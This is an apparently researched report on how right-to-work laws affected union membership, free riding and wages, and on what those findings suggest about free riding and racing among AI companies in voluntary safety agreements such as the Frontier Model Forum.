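Official figures show that nonmembers in Michigan rose from an average of 4.5% of covered workers in 2007 to 2012 to 8.3% in 2014 to 2023, when the law was in force. These figures come from a household survey and vary a good deal from year to year, but a near doubling over such long periods is probably more than noise. Still, most of the decline in Michigan's union membership came from a smaller share of jobs under union contracts, rather than from the rise in nonmembers. Between 2012 and 2023, membership fell by 3.8 percentage points and coverage by 3.0.

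The national figures for 2025 suggest the same thing. Nonmembers made up 17% of covered workers in right-to-work states and 9% elsewhere, so free riding does seem more common where the law allows it. But if every covered nonmember in the right-to-work states had joined, membership there would have risen only from 5.3% to 6.4%, still less than half the 14.3% in the other states.

Free riding may have done a lot of harm even if few covered workers are nonmembers, because it can destroy a union, and the workers that union represented then no longer count as covered. Suppose a state has 10,000 workers, of whom 1,000 work in ten unionized workplaces of 100 people each. In each of these workplaces, 90 people belong to the union, so 9% of the state's workers are members and 10% of covered workers are nonmembers.

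The state then passes a right-to-work law. In two workplaces, half the members stop paying, the union can no longer afford to do its job, and the contract eventually lapses. Eight unionized workplaces remain, with 720 members among 800 covered workers. Union density has fallen from 9% to 7.2%, but nonmembers are still 10% of covered workers. A survey would find no increase in free riding, because the workers who stopped paying are no longer covered by a contract.

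The same figures could result without anyone quitting. A union may not try to organize a new workplace if it expects too few people there to pay. Workers may also see less reason to vote for a union that will be short of money. Ellwood and Fine found that organizing fell sharply after the older laws passed, which fits this explanation.

The six more recent adopters don't fit it as well, because the laws didn't appear to harm union formation through elections. But a union that wins an election still has to negotiate a contract, and it might fail. Unionized companies might also shrink while nonunion companies grow. It remains unclear how much each contributed.

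New workers who don't join may affect union membership more than members who quit. Bauer and Cole found that only about 66% of union members in 2025 reported being members a year earlier, although some of this apparent turnover comes from survey respondents answering incorrectly. With this much turnover, a union could lose a large part of its membership over several years if people taking unionized jobs chose not to join, even if nobody resigned.

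*Janus* ended agency fees for public employees in many states at once, which should have made free riding much more common. But one test found no evidence that the decision changed coverage, free riding or any other union outcome. Its data ended in 2019, about a year and a half after the decision, so it could have missed a slow decline. Bauer and Cole report that union density among state and local government workers fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2025, though many things besides *Janus* could have caused this. Across the whole public sector, including federal workers, 32.9% of employees were union members in 2025, only slightly below 35.7% in 1985.

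So Olson was right that compulsory payment helps unions, but wrong to expect most of them to fail without it. Many workers keep paying when they could stop, partly because some unions give members benefits that nonmembers don't get. His argument may still explain why so few workplaces in right-to-work states have a union in the first place. Judging voluntary agreements only by how many members still pay would overlook agreements that ended or never started.

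### Workers who never wanted the union

Some covered nonmembers would not have paid for the contract even if that were the only way to get it. Others are free riders in the economic sense, who would pay if necessary but choose not to because the law doesn't require it. For example, a worker might think the contract is worth $900 a year but not pay the $600 annual dues.

A second worker values the contract at $200. This worker also benefits without paying, but would never have paid $600 for it. A third would rather negotiate alone and thinks the contract does more harm than good, so it makes little sense to call this worker a free rider. A 1995 article on right-to-work laws by the economist Russell Sobel examined the difference between free riders and workers who don't value the union enough to pay for it.

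The difference matters for deciding whether compulsory dues are fair. The first worker would still gain $300 overall, but the second would lose $400 and the third more than $600, even if the money helped everyone else.

The Washington Policy Center's *The Myth of Free Riders in Right to Work States* defends reluctant workers like these, arguing that unions use their exclusive position to make people pay and then call the reluctant ones free riders. It proposes letting public employees represent themselves and releasing unions from any duty to serve those who do. This would end free riding, since anyone who refused to pay would lose the union's help, but one union would no longer bargain for everyone in the workplace.

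Official statistics don't distinguish between these three workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks people whether they belong to a union and, if they don't, whether a union contract covers their job, but it doesn't ask why they didn't join. In right-to-work states, 17% of covered workers are nonmembers. That figure is close to an upper limit on free riding by people who would have been willing to pay, and the true share could be much lower.

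### Wisconsin's Act 10

Wisconsin's Act 10, which took effect in June 2011, banned compulsory payments to most public-sector unions. It also narrowed what those unions could bargain over and required them to win an annual vote to keep their right to represent workers. The state extended right-to-work rules to private companies in 2015.

Michigan is a useful comparison because it is a neighboring state whose right-to-work law took effect in 2013. The table shows union members as a share of all employees. It uses the Michigan series and three releases covering Wisconsin: the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Membership in Wisconsin* (2012), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2019) and the national release for 2025.

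| Year | Michigan | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16.5% | 14.2% |
| 2011 | 17.5% | 13.3% |
| 2018 | 14.5% | 8.1% |
| 2025 | 13.0% | 6.4% |

From 2010 to 2025, the union membership rate fell by 7.8 percentage points in Wisconsin and 3.5 in Michigan. The number of union members in Wisconsin dropped from 339,000 in 2011 to 173,000 in 2025.

Most of the union members Wisconsin lost were public employees. Nearly half of the state's public employees belonged to a union in 1985, and fewer than 20% do now, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. CEPR found that this decline was by far the largest in any state and that the steepest losses came around the passage of Act 10. Private-sector membership also fell, from more than 17% to less than 5%, so Act 10 can't explain the whole decline in union membership.

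Free riding inside unionized workplaces explains little of the decline either. In 2025, Wisconsin had about 29,000 workers who were covered by union contracts but weren't members, and if all of them had joined, the membership rate would have been only 7.5%. The state lost most of its union contracts or the jobs they covered. Act 10 gave workers less reason to want a union by limiting what unions could bargain over, and it required most public-sector unions to win a recertification vote every year. Wisconsin's experience is therefore poor evidence of the effect of ending compulsory payment alone.

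### Michigan's repeal

In 2023 Michigan became the first state in almost six decades to repeal a right-to-work law, and the repeal took effect in February 2024. If compulsory payment were all unions needed, membership might recover.

So far there is little sign of this. The share of Michigan employees who were union members rose from 12.8% in 2023 to 13.4% in 2024, then fell to 13.0% in 2025. In *Union Membership Declines Slightly in Michigan During 2025* (2026), the state reported a loss of 15,000 members in 2025. Michigan had 564,000 union members in 2023 and 566,000 in 2025, a difference far too small for a household survey to detect reliably. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also advises caution with the 2025 state figures, because they come from a small sample and a government shutdown prevented it from collecting October's data.

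It is too early to call Michigan's repeal a failure. Repeal allows compulsory payments but doesn't impose them, so each union still has to persuade an employer to include them in a contract. Public employees remain exempt from these payments under *Janus*, whatever Michigan does. If right-to-work laws hurt unions mostly by discouraging new contracts, membership would have to recover through organizing, which takes years.

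Membership figures could also miss an early benefit, because a worker who starts paying an agency fee under a new contract still counts as a covered nonmember, just like one who pays nothing. Michigan had about 59,000 covered nonmembers in 2023 and 54,000 in 2025, and the official figures don't show how many now pay.

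## How right-to-work laws affected wages and bargaining strength

Right-to-work laws probably lower wages slightly. In states that adopted one after 2010, the main before-and-after estimate is that the laws lowered average pay by about 1%, with larger losses in heavily unionized industries. Some economists find no loss, and a study of six recent laws found that union workers' pay rose.

A law that merely lets workers stop paying their union could lower wages. The union would collect less in dues, so it could afford fewer organizers and lawyers and less strike pay. It would win fewer new contracts, and employers would take its strike threats less seriously and offer smaller raises. Nonunion companies that had been matching union pay would then have less reason to raise their own wages.

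Researchers have measured some of these steps much better than others. The evidence on dues is thin. Brown Political Review, a student magazine, puts the loss to Michigan's unions at more than $50 million a year. That would be about $850 for each of the state's roughly 59,000 covered nonmembers in 2023, which is high but not impossible. Organizing fell sharply after the older laws passed, though the evidence for recent laws is mixed. The effect on strikes is harder to isolate. Bloomberg Law's *Do Right-to-Work Laws Really Impact Union Strength?* (2019) found that unions in right-to-work states generally did worse at organizing and picketing but better on earnings. Because the study compares whole states, it can't show how much of the difference the laws caused.

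There is far more evidence on pay.

### Pay before and after the laws

Fortin and colleagues compared wages in the five states that recently adopted right-to-work laws with wages in states that never passed one, as they had done for union coverage. Hourly pay fell by about 1.2%. The drop was larger for women (1.8%) than for men (0.7%), probably because women hold more of the public-sector jobs where unions declined the most.

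Pay fell most in construction, education and public administration, by an average of 2.5%. NBER's *Impacts of Right-to-Work Laws on Unionization and Wages*, a summary of the same research, reports a loss of more than 4% in those industries five years after adoption. Like the coverage results, these estimates depend heavily on Wisconsin's public employees, who were also subject to Act 10's other restrictions.

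Fortin and colleagues also compared industries. Unions cover about half of workers in education and public administration in states without right-to-work laws, but less than a quarter in right-to-work states. They cover few finance workers in either group of states. If the laws lower pay, teachers should earn less relative to bank employees in right-to-work states than in other states.

The data roughly match this. Relative to lightly unionized industries, coverage in the three most unionized ones was about 20 percentage points lower in right-to-work states, and pay about 7.5% lower. In manufacturing, health care and transportation, coverage was about 8 points lower and pay 1.5% lower. These figures average results for men, women and all workers over three periods between 1983 and 2019.

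Comparing industries gives more precise estimates and can detect effects that take decades to appear, because many states have had right-to-work laws since the 1940s. It also requires a stronger assumption, that the pay gap between teachers and bank employees would be the same in every state if none had such a law. This may not hold, because state and local governments set most pay in education and public administration, and voters who want low taxes might support both a right-to-work law and low salaries for teachers.

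*Wage and Employment Effects of Right-to-Work Laws in the 2010s* (Wexler, 2022) avoids some of these problems by studying private employers. It uses the records that companies file for unemployment insurance in the same five states. Average weekly earnings fell by about 1.3% in industries with above-average union coverage, such as manufacturing and construction, and did not change noticeably in the others. Since these figures leave out public employees, Act 10's restrictions on public unions can't directly explain the drop.

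### Why nonunion pay might fall too

Union workers earn more than similar nonunion workers. In Fortin and colleagues' data, the difference in log wages is 0.16, or about 17%. Some of this gap may exist because unions organize companies that would have paid well anyway. *Union Membership and Compulsory Dues Do Not Increase Workers' Overall Living Standards* (Sherk 2015), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites several studies that compared workplaces where employees voted for a union with similar ones where they voted against it. Most found little or no gain in pay. But many of these studies relied on close votes, and Fortin and colleagues suggest that votes may be close where workers expect a union to gain little.

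Right-to-work laws offer another way to estimate how much a union contract raises pay. If a law affects pay only by reducing the number of union jobs, dividing the fall in average wages by the fall in union coverage gives the effect of a union job on pay. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. Fortin and colleagues' preferred estimate of this kind is 0.35 log points, or about 42%.

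To see why an estimate of 0.35 is so high, imagine 100 workers with similar pay, 20 of whom lose their union contract because of the law. If those 20 each lost 16% of their pay, the usual union gap, and nobody else lost anything, average pay would fall by about 3%. The estimate implies that it fell by about 7%. Either the 20 workers lost more than twice the usual gap, or some of the other 80 also lost pay.

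Fortin and colleagues suspect that the others lost pay. The **union threat effect** is the rise in pay at nonunion employers that want to keep a union out. Similarly, an AI company might adopt some safety practices to avoid pressure to join a consortium. If a right-to-work law makes a union drive less likely, a nonunion employer can offer smaller raises. Earlier work by the same three economists found that threat effects roughly double unions' effect on pay in a local industry, which would account for most of the difference between 0.16 and 0.35.

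This interpretation is reasonable, but the data can't confirm it directly. The workers who lose a contract because of the law may be the ones who gained most from having it. The estimate would also be too high if right-to-work states paid teachers less for unrelated reasons. The before-and-after comparison gives an even larger figure, 0.66, but its margin of error is so wide that it adds little evidence.

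Wexler found another sign of a threat effect. Average earnings fell most in the states and industries where the gap between union and nonunion pay widened most. If union workers alone had lost pay, the gap should have narrowed. Wexler also considered whether employers had cut pay because they saw a right-to-work law as a sign that other business-friendly laws were coming. Missouri passed a law that voters overturned before it could take effect, so employers there got the signal without any change in the rules for unions. A comparison of Missouri with Kentucky, where a similar law did take effect, did not support this explanation.

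By contrast, Sherk's view of unions implies that weakening them should raise nonunion pay. In his account, unions raise their members' wages by making labor more expensive, so unionized companies hire fewer people. The workers they don't hire compete for nonunion jobs and push down pay there. This effect could operate alongside the threat effect, but the recent evidence suggests that the threat effect is larger.

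### Older laws and longer records

The first states to pass right-to-work laws are a useful test because Congress determined when the laws could take effect. Five states passed them before federal law allowed it, and seven more followed within months of the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947. Rinz's *The Effects of “Right to Work” Laws on Wages* uses census data to compare men's wages in these 12 states with wages elsewhere in 1940, 1950 and 1960.

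Wages in states with right-to-work laws fell by 1.9% relative to other states, but this was not statistically significant. The result rules out an increase of more than about 1.9% at the usual level of confidence. In transportation, construction and mining, where more than two-thirds of workers belonged to unions, wages grew 10.9% less relative to other industries than in states without the laws.

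That larger estimate dropped to 4.9% and was no longer statistically significant when Rinz used only the 20 comparison states with the most similar wages in 1940. The census did not collect enough information to calculate hourly pay before 1940, so nobody can check whether wages in the two groups of states were already diverging. Unions were much stronger in these industries then than they are now, so the same law would probably have a smaller effect today.

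On the Marxist Sociology Blog, sociologist Tom VanHeuvelen describes a study that tracked the same people's earnings between 1968 and 2019. Wages fell by about 5% after a state passed a right-to-work law, mostly among union members. Because the study followed individuals, the results can't come simply from different people moving into union jobs.

Still, an average loss of 5% is hard to explain if the losses fell mainly on members. If a fifth of workers belonged to a union and nobody else lost anything, members would have had to lose a quarter of their pay. Either nonmembers also lost a good deal, or something besides the law contributed. VanHeuvelen also found that people who moved to a right-to-work state earned less. Broader political and economic differences between the states fully accounted for this, though VanHeuvelen considers those differences partly a result of the laws.

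A 2005 study by Henry Farber and the later one by Eren and Ozbeklik both found that Oklahoma's law had no noticeable effect on wages. The law lowered private-sector membership by only about 1.35 percentage points, so even if each lost union job meant a 17% pay cut, average pay would have fallen by only about 0.2%, a change few studies could detect. Farber also studied Idaho's 1985 law and estimated that nonunion pay fell. Wexler describes that fall as significant but Rinz describes it as insignificant, so it is weak support for a threat effect.

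### The argument over living costs

The Economic Policy Institute and the Heritage Foundation have argued over whether similar workers earn less in right-to-work states. In 2015 the Institute estimated that they earned 3.2% less, after accounting for education, occupation, living costs and other differences.

Sherk objected that this adjusted for only about three-quarters of the difference in living costs. Iowa's prices, for example, were about 10% below the national average, so the Institute's model would predict wages about 7.7% lower there. But a worker in Iowa could earn 10% less and still afford nearly the same things. If Iowa's wages were 10% lower, the model would leave about two points of that gap unexplained and could attribute some of it to the right-to-work law.

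When Sherk adjusted wages for local living costs, the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.7%. In the private sector it was 0.1%. State and local government employees earned about 5% less in right-to-work states, perhaps because their unions had less money to help elect sympathetic politicians.

Sherk's main comparison, like the Institute's at the time, held union membership constant. This leaves out some of the law's possible effect, since a right-to-work law might lower pay partly by lowering membership. When Sherk stopped holding membership constant, private-sector wages were 1.3% lower in right-to-work states, but the difference was still not statistically significant.

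The Economic Policy Institute estimated the gap at 6.7% in 2026. In its new model, a state with 10% lower prices has about 9.4% lower wages, so Sherk's objection is much weaker. Adjusting fully for prices would probably reduce the gap by only about half a percentage point.

The Institute does not attribute the whole gap to right-to-work laws, and its figures suggest that other policies matter. Using consistent methods, it found that the gap grew from 4.7% in 2010–2012 to 6.7% in 2023–2025. New right-to-work laws can't explain this growth because the main comparison excludes states that changed their laws after 2011. Other policies changed over a similar period. The average minimum wage was 29 cents lower in right-to-work states in 2009 and $5.36 lower by 2026.

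Reasonable-looking choices can also produce the opposite result. Mackinac Center (2024), from a Michigan think tank that supports the laws, used the same data as the Institute's earlier study and found modestly higher wages in right-to-work states. Comparing pay across states at one time can't settle the question if the answer depends this much on what a researcher adjusts for. Studies that follow pay after a law changes are more informative, though less precise.

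### How union pay can rise

*Essays on Collective Bargaining and Strikes*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, examined the six right-to-work laws that states adopted between 2001 and 2017. It found that the laws widened the gap between union and nonunion wages by up to five percentage points and that union wages themselves rose. These findings seem to contradict the idea that such laws weaken unions' ability to negotiate.

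One possible reason is that the weakest unions drop out of the average. Suppose two unionized factories of the same size pay $36 and $28 an hour, so the average union wage is $32. After a right-to-work law passes, the union at the lower-paying factory folds and pay there drops to $26. The other union survives but accepts $35. The average union wage rises from $32 to $35, even though workers at both factories earn less.

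A weaker threat effect could also widen the gap between union and nonunion pay by making nonunion pay fall faster, but it wouldn't explain why union wages rose.

Unions might also bargain harder when workers can refuse to pay them. The dissertation models union leaders who care more about the size of their organization than about their members' pay. These leaders may accept a worse deal than workers could get by striking, and compulsory payments can make this more likely. When payment is voluntary, leaders have to give workers a reason to keep paying.

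Surveys of well-being provide some support for this. Makridis (2020) found that life satisfaction and confidence in the economy rose after states adopted right-to-work laws, mostly among union workers, and suggested that competition had pushed unions to provide better services. But *Assessing the Employee Welfare Impact of Right-To-Work Laws* (Amini and Kashefi-Pour, 2025) found that employee welfare declined, especially at companies in highly unionized industries.

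VanHeuvelen found that the pay advantage of union membership roughly halved for low- and middle-wage workers, which is harder to reconcile with the dissertation's results. The two studies cover different years and groups of workers. VanHeuvelen also tracked individuals, so workers stay in the data even if their union folds, and those workers may suffer the largest losses.

### Contracts, profits and elections

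Contracts show bargaining strength more directly than average wages do. In *The economic impact of right-to-work laws*, Chava, Danis and Hsu (2020) studied negotiated raises in Indiana, Michigan, Oklahoma, West Virginia and Wisconsin. Georgia Tech's *Right-to-Work Laws Establish Lower Wages and Union Bargaining Power* reports that they used wage data from 19,574 contracts nationwide, and that both wage growth and the number of contracts fell.

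One study estimated that right-to-work laws reduced wage growth by 0.6 percentage points over about a year, according to the Union Label and Service Trades Department, a labor organization. Wages in the study grew by 2.9% and inflation was 2.6%, according to IAM District 141, part of the Machinists union. The estimated loss is about a fifth of the typical raise and twice the amount by which that raise exceeded inflation.

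This is some of the best evidence that right-to-work laws reduce unions' bargaining strength. It also makes it less likely that unions generally responded by bargaining harder, though some may have.

Employers seem to have gained from right-to-work laws. Chava and colleagues found that after the laws passed, companies increased investment and hiring, and profits rose at companies that rely heavily on labor. Dividends and executive pay also rose. Companies carried less debt, which fits a theory that employers borrow partly to leave less cash for unions to demand.

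Investors had apparently expected something similar decades earlier. In *Right-to-Work Laws: New Evidence from the Stock Market*, Abraham and Voos examined daily share prices while Louisiana debated its law in 1976 and Idaho debated its own in 1985 and 1986. They compared companies that did much of their business in one of these states with companies in the same industries located mainly elsewhere. Shareholders' wealth rose when the laws passed.

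Opinion in both states had already turned against unions, so investors were probably reacting to the laws rather than to news that unions were unpopular. The Idaho result is less clear because the legislature passed the law over the governor's veto in early 1985, but voters did not confirm it until November 1986. Share prices also reflect only investors' expectations, which may have included further business-friendly laws.

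Unions also bargain through politics, especially when their members work for the government. Sherk notes that the national headquarters of AFSCME, a large public employees' union, spent a third of its $200 million budget on politics and lobbying in 2014. Losing dues could therefore weaken a union in elections as well as in negotiations.

*From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson, 2018) compared neighboring counties on either side of a state border to measure the effects of right-to-work laws. The laws reduced the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.5 percentage points and turnout by 2 to 3 points. Unions gave less money to Democratic candidates, and fewer potential Democratic voters reported being contacted about voting. State policy then became more conservative.

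Comparing neighbors accounts for many differences between states, but a Republican government that passes a right-to-work law may also change voting rules or other policies at about the same time. VanHeuvelen found that politicians, policies and public opinion moved to the right after the laws passed. If the laws caused even part of this shift, studies that look only at union contracts will miss some of the laws' effect on pay.

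### Jobs, investment and freedom of association

Supporters of right-to-work laws argue that the laws attract employers, which could raise wages by increasing demand for workers. Sherk quotes a consultant who said that 35% to 40% of automotive manufacturers insist on locating in a right-to-work state. After Warren County, Kentucky, passed its own right-to-work ordinance in December 2014, local officials received inquiries about 47 development projects within six months. These were only expressions of interest, but they suggest that employers pay attention to the laws.

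The Heritage Foundation's *How Unions and Right-to-Work Laws Affect the Economy* cites a study that may help explain this. It found that companies whose workers narrowly voted to unionize were 10 percentage points more likely to go out of business within seven years than those whose workers narrowly voted against it.

The evidence on total employment is weaker. Sherk found unemployment about 1.2 percentage points lower in right-to-work states, but as with the wage comparisons, the states differ in many other ways. Thomas Holmes found in 1998 that manufacturing employment was higher on the right-to-work side of state borders, but he treated the laws as a marker for business-friendly policy in general and did not credit them with the whole difference. Rowe (2016) supports this caution in *The Impact of Right-to-Work Laws on Wages and Employment*, which reports that gaps in manufacturing along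 Oklahoma's borders existed before the state's law and remained afterward.

Wexler found no significant change in the number of jobs or workplaces after the recent laws, and Rinz found almost none after 1947. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Chava and colleagues' finding that companies hired more, because some of those workers may have come from other employers. States without the laws have also offered employers more attractive tax incentives, which could hide some of the laws' effect in comparisons between states.

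Manhattan Institute's *Workers, Wages, and Economic Mobility* compares counties along state borders to argue that the laws have long-run benefits. From 1940 to 2010, population grew 19.1 percentage points more on the right-to-work side. Child poverty was 2.29 points lower there, and children were more likely to move up the income ladder. People don't usually move to places with poor prospects, so these results are evidence against the view that the laws simply make workers worse off. But differences in taxes, schools and other policies could also have contributed over those 70 years.

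ILEPI's *The Effects of “Right-to-Work” Regulations on Worker Earnings, Union Membership* (2023), which is sympathetic to repealing right-to-work laws, found that hourly earnings were 4% lower over a decade under these laws, while labor force participation was slightly higher.

Many supporters would favor the laws even if they brought no jobs. The Heritage Foundation argues that workers should not have to give money to groups whose agenda they oppose. In states without these laws, private-sector workers can already refuse to fund a union's political activities, but they may also dislike its bargaining goals. Sherk observes that highly skilled employees often prefer performance-based raises to the seniority-based raises that unions tend to seek. Someone who accepts that right-to-work laws reduce average pay by 1% could still think that workers should be free not to pay union fees.

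### How strong the evidence is

The confidence ratings below reflect how well the studies separate a law's effects from other differences between states, and how far they agree.

| Outcome | Direction | Estimated size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wages | Probably down | About 1% after recent laws; some studies find no change and others 4% to 5% | Moderate on direction, low on size |
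| Pay in heavily unionized industries | Down | 1.3% among private employers; 2.5% with public employees included | Moderate |
| Nonunion pay | Probably down | No reliable separate figure for the law's effect | Low to moderate |
| Gap between union and nonunion pay | Unclear | Up by as much as five points, or halved for low- and middle-wage members | Low |
| Negotiated raises | Down | 0.6 percentage points over about a year | Moderate |
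| Share prices of affected companies | Up | Rose in both Louisiana and Idaho | Moderate for Louisiana, lower for Idaho |
| Company investment and profits | Up | Profit gains at labor-intensive companies | Low to moderate |
| Total employment | Little change, possibly up | Near zero in Wexler and Rinz | Low to moderate |
| Democratic presidential vote | Down | 3.5 percentage points | Moderate |

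## Which lessons from unions apply to AI companies

The argument from unions to AI companies has four steps:

1. Workers who get the benefits of a union contract without having to pay for it often stop paying.
2. A union that loses those payments gets weaker.
3. AI companies outside a safety agreement are like those workers, because they share its benefits and don't have to pay.
4. So a voluntary AI safety agreement will get weaker too.

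The claims about unions are roughly right. The comparison with AI companies is only half right, and the conclusion would need rewording even if the comparison were exact.

### Testing the steps

Most workers keep paying union dues, even in right-to-work states, though some stop. One reason may be that coworkers influence each other. Naidu (2022), in *Is There Any Future for a US Labor Movement?*, describes a survey that asked workers how willing they would be to strike, pay dues or sign a petition if a given share of their coworkers did the same. Willingness rose by about half a point on a four-point scale as that share went from none to all. A free rider would, if anything, become less willing as more coworkers took part. The questions were hypothetical, and Naidu thinks free riding is also common, but the answers suggest that a rise or fall in membership can lead to further change in the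 same direction.

Unions also seem to get weaker when they can't require workers to pay. They win smaller raises and hold fewer contracts, although nobody knows how much of this comes from unpaid dues.

Right-to-work laws took away unions' power to compel payment. No AI consortium, including the Frontier Model Forum, has ever had that power. The union evidence therefore suggests that a voluntary agreement will be smaller or weaker than one that could make every company pay, but it doesn't show that the Forum will decline from where it is now.

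### How the parts match

| In a union | In an AI safety agreement | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Dues | Fees, staff time, outside testing and delayed releases | Well for fees, badly for delays |
| Covered worker who doesn't pay | Outsider that shares the benefits | Partly, because the outsider also competes with members |
| Nonunion company | Outsider that releases its models sooner | Well |
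| Better pay and conditions | Fewer accidents, more public trust, milder regulation | Partly, because these gains are less certain |
| Employer | Regulators and the public | Badly, because neither signs a contract |
| Strike | Members jointly hold back their models | Badly, because outsiders can keep selling theirs |
| Legal right to represent everyone in a workplace | No counterpart | – |
| Duty to represent nonmembers | No counterpart | – |
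| Right-to-work law | No counterpart, because payment was never compulsory | – |

AI consortia lack the right of representation that unions have, and this difference matters a great deal. A union can ask for an election once 30% of the workers in a proposed bargaining unit sign cards. If it wins, the employer has to negotiate with it, though Naidu notes that only about half of these negotiations produce a contract. An AI consortium can't hold an election like this, so even a testing rule that every member of the Forum agreed on wouldn't apply to xAI.

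Union members elect their leaders and approve their contracts, but the public has no vote on the safety commitments of leading AI labs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes these commitments as pledges by self-selected participants, with no democratic authorization and no forum where the labs must justify their decisions.

A consortium of AI companies also has no one to bargain with. An employer can promise a union a raise in writing, but the public can't promise to trust AI companies, and legislators who hold off on a law this year can pass it next year. Members therefore take on safety commitments without knowing what they will get in return.

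### Two kinds of outsider

Right-to-work studies are about covered nonmembers, who work alongside union members under the same contract. They may pay no dues, but they can't undercut the members, because the contract sets the same wage for both. A nonunion competitor, by contrast, gets no help from the union but can charge less and take the unionized company's customers.

Hirsch (2008), in *Sluggish Institutions in a Dynamic World*, argues that competition of this kind is the most fundamental reason for the decline of private-sector unions. A unionized company can prosper with high labor costs if its competitors have similar costs, but it struggles when rivals with lower costs appear. Between 1973 and 2006, American manufacturing lost 6 million union members and gained about 1.5 million nonunion workers. Job shifts between industries explain only about a fifth of the fall in private-sector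 union density between 1983 and 2002. *Accounting for the Decline in Private Sector Unionization* traces virtually all of the change during the 1980s to faster growth of nonunion jobs within the same sectors.

These figures fit Hirsch's explanation but don't prove it, since determined resistance by employers could have produced the same pattern. Naidu puts more weight on that resistance and on labor law, and thinks American markets are less competitive than Hirsch assumed.

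An AI company that stays outside a voluntary safety agreement resembles both a worker covered by a union contract who hasn't joined the union and a nonunion company. xAI, for example, can benefit from the Forum's work without paying, and it can win customers when a member delays a model.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effects of free riding from those of racing for a prize. In Gan's model, three labs compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab ignores most of the danger its speed creates for the others, which is a form of free riding, and each hopes to win the prize by arriving early. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. It falls to 33% if each lab takes full account of the danger it creates but still competes for the prize, and to 12% if the labs still ignore most of the danger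 to others but speed no longer helps them win.

Competition therefore does more harm than free riding in this scenario. However, Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at an assumed speed, so the model can't show how strong competition really is. In a milder scenario, where the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, free riding does somewhat more harm than competition. Still, the right-to-work evidence measures only what happens when people stop paying, and losing customers to outsiders could be the larger problem for an AI agreement.

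### Why an AI agreement may be more fragile

Union dues are a small, known cost, for example $600 a year, but an AI company that delays a model might lose customers for good. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why an early lead can last. Customers may find it costly to switch, and the leader gets first pick of scarce hardware, data and researchers. But the paper also points out that later companies can learn from the leader's research and know more about the market and its regulation, so coming second isn't always a disaster.

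AI companies' stated missions may not protect an agreement from this pressure. In its charter, OpenAI expresses concern about a race that leaves too little time for safety precautions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the charter but warns that the labs are still private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors.

Slow rule changes could add to the cost of membership. American employers and unions typically renegotiate their contracts about every three years, and Hirsch argues that this makes unionized companies slow to adjust when markets change. AI companies release new models several times a year, so a detailed testing rule could soon become useless. Members would keep paying to follow it while outsiders spent their money on something better.

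### Why it may be sturdier

An AI consortium has far fewer members than a typical union, so each can watch the others. A company can examine a rival's model once it is on sale, but not during development. Having few companies may also make the race less intense. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four.

One AI company's caution can make everyone safer, whereas one worker's dues make almost no difference to a union contract. In Gan's model of three labs, if one slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the other two also slow somewhat. The risk then falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction all three could achieve together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader may also pause, even while its rival races to catch up.

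In Gan's model, a promise by every company to slow down wouldn't last, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

AI companies can also withhold some benefits from nonmembers, whereas a union has to represent nonmembers fairly. No law requires the Forum to warn xAI about a newly discovered attack, for example. This gives members some leverage over outsiders, but withholding a warning could leave the outsider's customers exposed and lead to an accident that hurts the whole industry.

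### Outsiders that raise their own standards

Some nonunion employers raise pay to keep a union out, and an AI company might likewise improve its safety practices to avoid regulation. It might also do so to keep staff and customers. Western and Rosenfeld (2011) argue in *Unions, Norms, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* that American unions helped establish norms of fair pay that reached nonunion workers, whose wages were less unequal in highly unionized regions and industries. If the Forum's members all published their safety tests, job applicants and business customers might come to expect the same from xAI.

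The evidence for the union threat effect is mixed. Farber's *Nonunion Wage Rates and the Threat of Unionization* found very little relationship between nonunion pay and a worker's predicted likelihood of being unionized. The effect was clearer in industries that the government deregulated in the late 1970s and early 1980s, where regulation had been central to union strength. Employers may respond only when the threat is serious.

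A company can stay out of one AI agreement and still make safety commitments under another. xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’* that Microsoft and Amazon, both Forum members, did not sign it.

An outsider that already does some safety work should be easier to recruit than a pure free rider. In the six-firm example, joining leaves a firm worse off by 7. A firm that already did 40% of a member's safety work would be worse off by only 4.2.

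A successful AI agreement may weaken the pressure on nonmembers, whereas a stronger union increases it. Nonunion employers have more reason to match a union's pay when the union is a greater threat to them. But if legislators leave the AI industry alone because a consortium's members behave well, companies outside it have less reason to be careful.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. They use "cooperate" to mean taking adequate safety precautions, which companies can do while still competing.

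- **High trust:** each company expects the others to be careful.
- **Shared upside:** companies gain a lot if all of them are careful.
- **Low exposure:** a careful company loses little if others are careless.
- **Low advantage:** a careless company gains little when others are careful.
- **Shared downside:** companies lose a lot if all of them are careless.

Suppose two companies get 8 each if both are careful and 0 each if neither is. If only one is careful, it loses 4 and its careless rival gets 6. A company then does better on average by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. That threshold falls to one half if the 8 rises to 10, the loss of 4 shrinks to 2, the careless rival's 6 falls to 4, or the 0 becomes a loss of 2. Any one of these changes is enough.

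Trust can't always solve the problem, though. If the careless rival got 10 instead of 6, each company would do better by being careless whatever the other did. The six-firm example has the same difficulty, since a firm that quits a full agreement gets 15 instead of 8.

It is therefore crucial that companies gain little by breaking an agreement ("low advantage"), and this probably isn't true of AI companies. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives USB connectors as an example of a standard with low advantage, because a nonstandard plug won't fit most devices. But an AI model released without a safety test fits into a customer's software as easily as one that passed. Askell and colleagues add that companies are more tempted to break an agreement when the leaders are closely matched.

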